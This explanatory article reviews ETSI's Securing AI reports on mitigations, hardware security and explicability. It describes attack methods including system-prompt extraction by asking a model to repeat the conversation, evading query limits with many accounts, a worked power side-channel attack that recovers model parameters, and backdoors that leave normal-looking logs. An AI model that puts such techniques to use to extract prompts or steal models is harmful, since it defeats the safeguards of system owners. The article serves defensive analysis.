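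In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the method works even for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, although it typically gives this guarantee for only some of the inputs.

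A certificate is only as useful as its measure of distance, and the group cautioned that the usual measures match human perception poorly. Real attackers may not bother with tiny changes at all, and a guarantee about slight changes to pixels does not cover a cropped logo. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had been unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

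ETSI warned that most defences without such proofs target very specific attacks and are "easily broken once the attacker can adapt to known mitigations". Researchers have continued to defeat published defences by designing attacks around them. The group still considered breakable defences useful, because adapting takes effort that many attackers won't make. That is reasonable for a spam filter, but less so for a target that is worth the effort.

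The model-agnostic column is less reassuring than it seems because it relies heavily on detecting adversarial examples, and Vassilev and colleagues report a result that detection is as hard as building a robust classifier. Smoothing may help an operator who can't retrain a model. The group listed it as a training technique, but researchers have since obtained robustness certificates by putting a separate noise-removing model in front of a standard classifier.

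### Model theft

An attacker who copies a model through queries needs many answers, so the simplest defence is to limit how many each user can get. Attackers can get around this limit by using several accounts. If a good imitation takes 100,000 queries and the owner allows each account 1,000 a day, 100 accounts could collect enough answers in one day instead of the 100 days a single account would need. The group therefore included a monitor that estimates how much of a model several users could reconstruct together, although its designers built it for decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks.

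PRADA, another monitoring method, checks whether a user's successive queries follow the statistical pattern of normal use. In its designers' tests, it detected all the earlier theft attacks with no false alarms. ETSI noted that a thief can avoid detection by imitating ordinary queries. Owners can also return less information, for example by rounding the confidence scores given with each answer. This worked for decision trees but not for some other models.

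Watermarking and fingerprinting help an owner prove that a model was stolen. To watermark a model, the developer deliberately plants a backdoor by adding marked images to the training data, with labels that an independent model would be unlikely to produce. A suspect model that returns those labels is probably a copy. The survey claims only that watermarking identifies models whose parameters were taken directly, not every imitation.

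Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged. The owner looks for inputs close to the boundary between two answers, where independently trained models tend to disagree, and checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers as the original. Some fingerprints also identify models built to imitate the original by querying it, but a determined attacker can remove them. Neither technique prevents theft, and the owner can't use either one to test a copy that the thief keeps private.

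More recent evidence also suggests that model theft is hard to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues report that extracting an exact copy of a model through queries is impossible, and that extracting even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. But a thief may only need an approximation. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

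The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that companies use to adapt a language model, can also be a trade secret, and it is much quicker to steal. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered more than 60% of prompts, for certain models and data sets, with a small fixed set of queries such as a request to repeat the conversation. A daily limit on queries does not stop this attack because it needs so few.

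### Data extraction

Membership inference often exploits a model's confidence, which tends to be higher for records it was trained on. The model's owner can defend against this by obscuring the confidence scores. MemGuard, one method in the survey, adds noise that turns the scores into adversarial examples against the attacker's classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that need only the model's final answer, so hiding the scores is not enough.

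Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits what anyone can learn about a single record. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one person's record. In its basic form, the guarantee is that for every set *S* of possible results

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

This ε is a privacy budget and is unrelated to the distance in the section on evasion. At ε = 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker learns very little about whether you were in the data. Developers achieve this for a neural network by limiting each example's influence on the parameters and adding random noise at every training step.

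The noise reduces accuracy, and ETSI called the loss significant for large models with complex data. Developers can reduce the loss by choosing a larger ε, but this weakens the formal guarantee very quickly. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census release, which used ε = 19.61. On its own, a bound that loose would allow a result to become more than 300 million times as likely. The real leakage may be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers measure it by attacking their own models. Differential privacy also protects only the training data and gives no guarantee against theft of the model.

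### How well the report has aged

The group expected its catalogue to become outdated. It concluded that particular mitigations can become less effective, "yet mitigation approaches and their rationales remain". This has held up fairly well for evasion. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence that have proved resilient, and all three were in the 2021 survey.

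Some rationales have not lasted, though. One family of defences tried to hide the gradients, which attackers use to find changes to an input that raise the loss. The group reported that attackers can estimate the gradients, so the idea had failed before the survey appeared. The assumption that harmful data looks unusual has also become much harder to defend. The group treated the interaction between defences as an open research question, so a developer facing all five attacks gets no advice on how to combine the entries in the table.

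The survey's largest gap is prompt injection, which fits none of the five rows. The attacker does not need to touch the training data or keep the input close to a harmless original. Leadbeater hoped in 2021 for "inherently secure" applications, but Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection. They advise designers to assume that such attacks can succeed wherever a model reads untrusted material.

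The 2024 reissue did not bring the report up to date. It has the same 96 references as the original, none later than 2021, and the same five attacks in its table. ETSI has since extended its baseline requirements to generative AI, so chatbot developers now have a European Standard to meet, but the companion survey of defences relies on sources that predate ChatGPT.

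## The reports on hardware and on explicability

The defences in the mitigation survey mostly work on data, models and queries, and they rely on the owner controlling the computer that runs the system. An attacker who can read that computer's memory doesn't need thousands of queries to copy a model. In the Problem Statement, ETSI noted that specialised chips introduce "an entirely different threat surface" but left a full analysis out of scope.

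The group returned to the subject in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a 31-page Group Report. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023) is about how designers can account for what their systems do.

The group used the hardware report as the starting point for another on AI computing platforms, which ETSI (2023) published that February. In May 2026, ETSI (2026) extended the platform report into a Technical Specification, TS 104 033. ETSI (2025) had already turned the explicability report into a Technical Specification, TS 104 224, in March 2025.

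### What hardware protects

The hardware report covers hardware protections against the attacks in the mitigation survey, and hardware flaws that can make attacks worse. Alec Brusilovsky, the group's rapporteur, said in the announcement by ETSI (2022) that the security people want "depends on and stems from hardware security for AI". This resembles Leadbeater's remark about "assured trust underneath", and it has the same limit, since a secure chip can still run a poisoned model.

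The platform report lists the assets to protect: models, training and test data, user inputs, and training scripts, which are the programs that control how a model learns. ETSI describes 21 threats to these assets. Seven affect confidentiality, eight affect integrity and six affect availability.

In two of the threats, an attacker copies a model, either from a disk or from memory while the model is running. Encrypting the file would prevent the first attack but not the second, because the owner normally has to decrypt a model before using it.

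### Ordinary processors and accelerators

A central processing unit (CPU) runs almost any kind of program, but AI developers do most of their heavy computation on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), which perform many similar calculations at once. CPUs have side channels and other flaws too, but engineers have spent decades learning to isolate programs running on them from one another. An accelerator adds its own memory, internal software and drivers, each of which can have flaws.

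In a report for Google, the security consultancy NCC Group (2024) found that weaknesses in GPUs and NPUs range from side channels that leak data to flaws in the proprietary software that programs use to reach the chip. ETSI's platform framework therefore gives the accelerator its own start-up checks, unique key and protected area, rather than relying on the CPU to protect it. The framework also separates users who share an accelerator.

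### How a side channel leaks parameters

A side channel is information that a device gives off unintentionally as it works, for instance through its timing, power use or electromagnetic radiation. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret parameter *w*, a whole number from 1 to 255, by a series of inputs *x*ᵢ that the attacker knows. The attacker measures the power *p*ᵢ that each multiplication uses. In a simple model, this power rises with *H*, the number of ones in the binary form of the product. The attacker tries every possible value *g* and chooses the one whose predictions best follow the measurements:

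$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{1\le g\le 255}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(H(g\,x_i),\,p_i\big)$$

For an input of 3, a guess of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones. A guess of 11 gives 33, which is 100001 and has two. One noisy measurement isn't enough to tell which guess is right, but thousands often are. The guesses 5 and 10 would always give the same number of ones, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero, so real attacks need more detailed predictions.

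The method is powerful because the attacker can recover parameters one at a time. Recovering a thousand takes 255,000 guesses, whereas trying every combination would take 255 to the power of 1,000. The method is much harder to use on a data-centre GPU, which does thousands of multiplications at once and sits behind locked doors. A camera or a car is an easier target because an attacker can buy one and take it apart.

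ETSI wrote the platform framework for data centres and edge computing sites, which are smaller facilities close to users. In both the 2023 report and the 2026 specification, makers of phones and embedded devices "may also refer" to it. These devices, which attackers can most easily measure, are therefore outside its main scope.

### Protection and speed

According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a trusted execution environment encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the data stays protected even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. Confidential computing is the broader term for technologies that protect data in use as well as in storage and in transit.

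The owner of a model also needs to know what is running inside the protected area. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The owner checks the signature and the hash before releasing the key that decrypts the model. This lets a cloud company run a model that its own staff can't read. Side channels remain a concern, since encrypting memory does not hide how long a computation takes or how much power it uses.

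ETSI warned in 2020 that this protection can reduce speed, but gave no figure. At the time, protecting a large model usually meant running it on a CPU, which could be far too slow.

That choice is now less stark. The AI company Anthropic describes extending the protection to accelerators either by building it into them or by connecting them to a protected area on the CPU. Nvidia has offered built-in support since its H100 generation of GPUs. NIST has also drafted guidance on confidential computing for AI in the cloud, and TS 104 033 lists the protection of AI assets during processing as one of a platform's security services.

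Encrypting the data that pass between the CPU and the accelerator still takes some time. The relative slowdown depends on the ratio of data transfer to computation. If encryption adds 2 milliseconds to a request, it slows a 100-millisecond computation by 2% and a 10-millisecond one by 20%. The trade-off that ETSI described should therefore be much smaller for a large model that computes for a long time on a short text than for a small one that processes a stream of video.

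### From hardware to records

Leadbeater returned to AI security in July 2022, in a signed article that ETSI (2022) published in its magazine. He named platform security, transparency and traceability among the group's next topics. He also mentioned the theft of models and training data, which he had left out in 2021. He wrote that no mitigation strategy would achieve "100% security", a much more cautious claim than his earlier talk of "inherently secure" applications.

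The explicability report is about showing where a result came from, a problem related to attestation, which identifies the software that is running. ETSI defines explicability as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood", and compares it to showing your working. Transparency means that an action is open to inspection and has no hidden properties.

### What designers should write down

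The group divided the work into static explicability, which is mostly documentation of the system, and run-time explicability, a service that collects evidence while the system operates. A layperson should be able to follow the documentation. The table applies ETSI's headings to an imaginary bank that uses AI to assess loan applications.

| Part | What ETSI asks for | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
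| Static | Purpose of the system and role of the AI | Estimates whether an applicant will repay; staff review refusals |
| Static | Data sources and how to verify them | The bank's past loans; signed reports from a credit agency |
| Static | Purpose of each source | Past loans train the model; credit reports describe new applicants |
| Static | Checks on data quality and bias | Comparison of the training data with all applicants by age and region |
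| Static | Who is liable | The lending department for the model; the agency for its reports |
| Run-time | Processing between acquisition and curation | Removes names and irrelevant fields |
| Run-time | What changes the learning | Monthly retraining on loans that people repaid or defaulted on |
| Run-time | Events to log | Refusals, large approvals and model updates |
| Run-time | Performance target | 95% precision and 83% recall |

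The bank can fill in even the run-time rows before it launches the system, while the log builds up afterwards. The 2023 report gave little detail on the log, but TS 104 224 requires each entry to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends that the entry also include the time, the software versions, the hardware, and the data with their supply chain. For example, an entry might record that model version 4.2 refused an application at 14:02 on 3 March, on a particular server, using a particular credit report.

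That doesn't explain why the model rejected the applicant. ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, asks organisations to document the explanation of an outcome as well as the design of the system. ETSI also wants the rationale for a decision to be clear, but it warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system. It mainly refers designers to academic research for ways to explain individual decisions.

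The performance figures also need some care. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers, 800 of whom repaid. The model approves 700, and 665 of those repaid. Precision, the share of approvals that were correct, is 665/700, or 95%. Recall, the share of good borrowers whom the model approved, is 665/800, or about 83%. ETSI also wants both measures for live data, but acknowledges that they are reliable only when the right answers are known. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't properly measure recall in live use.

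### Trust or security?

The Problem Statement says that explainability is "more related to assurance and trust than to security", yet the security group gave it its own report. These positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish understanding an action from accounting for it. Understanding why a neural network refused a loan is mainly a matter of assurance, but accounting for the refusal means keeping evidence of which model, data and machine were involved, and security teams have long kept such evidence.

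ETSI compares run-time explicability to non-repudiation, a security service that prevents someone from later denying an action. It says the intent is different because explicability is meant to explain actions, not settle disputes. It also speaks of stopping AI components from "denying" that they took part. That is an odd word to use for software, but in practice the evidence would stop the bank from plausibly blaming a different system.

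Most of the measures in the 2023 report are record-keeping, so the group was right to treat it as security work. The 2020 remark still applies to the harder problem of explaining a neural network's reasoning, which the 2023 report does little to solve.

### What the records can and can't do

The benefit is clearest after an incident. Suppose the credit agency discovers in June that an intruder altered its data for two weeks in March. The bank has made 50,000 lending decisions in the meantime, but its records show that only one version of the model was trained on the altered data, and that this version made 6,000 of the decisions. The bank can withdraw that version and review those 6,000 cases. Without the records, it would have to treat all 50,000 as suspect.

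*TC SAI*, the ETSI committee's web page, now also lists a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The 2026 platform specification adds a bill of materials for models, an inventory of what went into them. In his 2022 article, Leadbeater wrote that such inventories for software are "even more important" in AI systems.

An investigation depends on the log being genuine. The platform report lists as a threat an attacker who changes the system clock, which scrambles the order of events and helps to hide an intrusion. Explicability therefore depends on hardware, since designers need a secure platform to protect their logs. TS 104 033 contains requirements for storing and transferring AI logs. Its only normative reference, meaning the only other document that ETSI considers necessary for applying it, is TS 104 224.

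Good records may not reveal a backdoor. If an attacker trained the bank's model to approve anyone who enters a certain unusual job title, the log would show a normal approval by the correct version of the model. Three fraudulent approvals added to the 700 in the test would lower precision only from 95% to 94.6%. The operator also decides in advance which events to log, so an unexpected kind of attack may leave no entry.

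Methods for explaining individual decisions can sometimes help uncover false patterns that models have learned. ETSI cites a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used such methods to find that one image classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. A backdoor is a similar shortcut, but investigators would probably need an input containing the trigger to notice it. An explanation of one decision also does not prove that the model will withstand a slightly different input.

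The requirements on data could be stronger. TS 104 224 makes every static element in the table mandatory except the checks on data quality, which are the most relevant to poisoning but are only "strongly recommended". A developer must also address at least one of three measures on the origin of data: identifying the source, verifying who is liable for it, or verifying its right to share the data. Identifying the source without verifying anything seems to be enough.

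ETSI's data supply chain report had suggested finding poisoned data by looking for values far outside the norm. The group corrected this point in its explicability report, noting that people can influence opinion by emphasizing data differently, without changing the data much, and that a filter may mistake real variation for an attack.

### Openness and theft

Documentation can also help attackers. ETSI answers this concern with the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everybody knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. ETSI likewise wants AI systems to be open without revealing their secrets.

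The comparison with a cipher is limited because a model's parameters are expensive to replace and each answer reveals a little about them, whereas a cipher's key is small, easy to replace and, in a good cipher, not revealed through use. If the bank tells applicants exactly which figures led to a refusal, it helps honest people correct mistakes, but it also helps a thief imitate the model and a fraudster adjust the next application.

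One compromise is to disclose more to some people than to others. ETSI expects high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act to be fully open "at least to the assessors". It wrote in 2023 that methods of preventing theft from an open system were "still under study and development", and the same sentence appears in the 2025 specification.

### What this adds against the five attacks

Hardware helps most against theft by someone with access to the machine, and records help most with tracing bad data. Neither does much against an attacker who uses the system as an ordinary customer would.

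| Attack | Hardware protection | Explicability records | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Blocks tampering with stored data and training scripts | Trace bad data to the models that used them | Data that were already bad on arrival |
| Backdoor | Detects an unauthorised replacement of the model | Help find the origin of a known backdoor | Hidden behaviour in an approved model |
| Evasion | Protects the model from changes, not from inputs | Help reconstruct an attack if the input is in the log | The wrong answer itself |
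| Model theft | Protects parameters in storage and memory | May show unusual access | Imitation through queries |
| Data extraction | Protects data on the machine | Identify whose data may have leaked | Leaks through the model's answers |

The platform framework includes a service that detects attacks on a running model, which is meant to narrow the last column. The research ETSI cites for this service includes PRADA, the model-theft monitor covered in the mitigation survey. Running such a detector on a secure platform stops an intruder from switching it off, but doesn't make it better at detecting theft.
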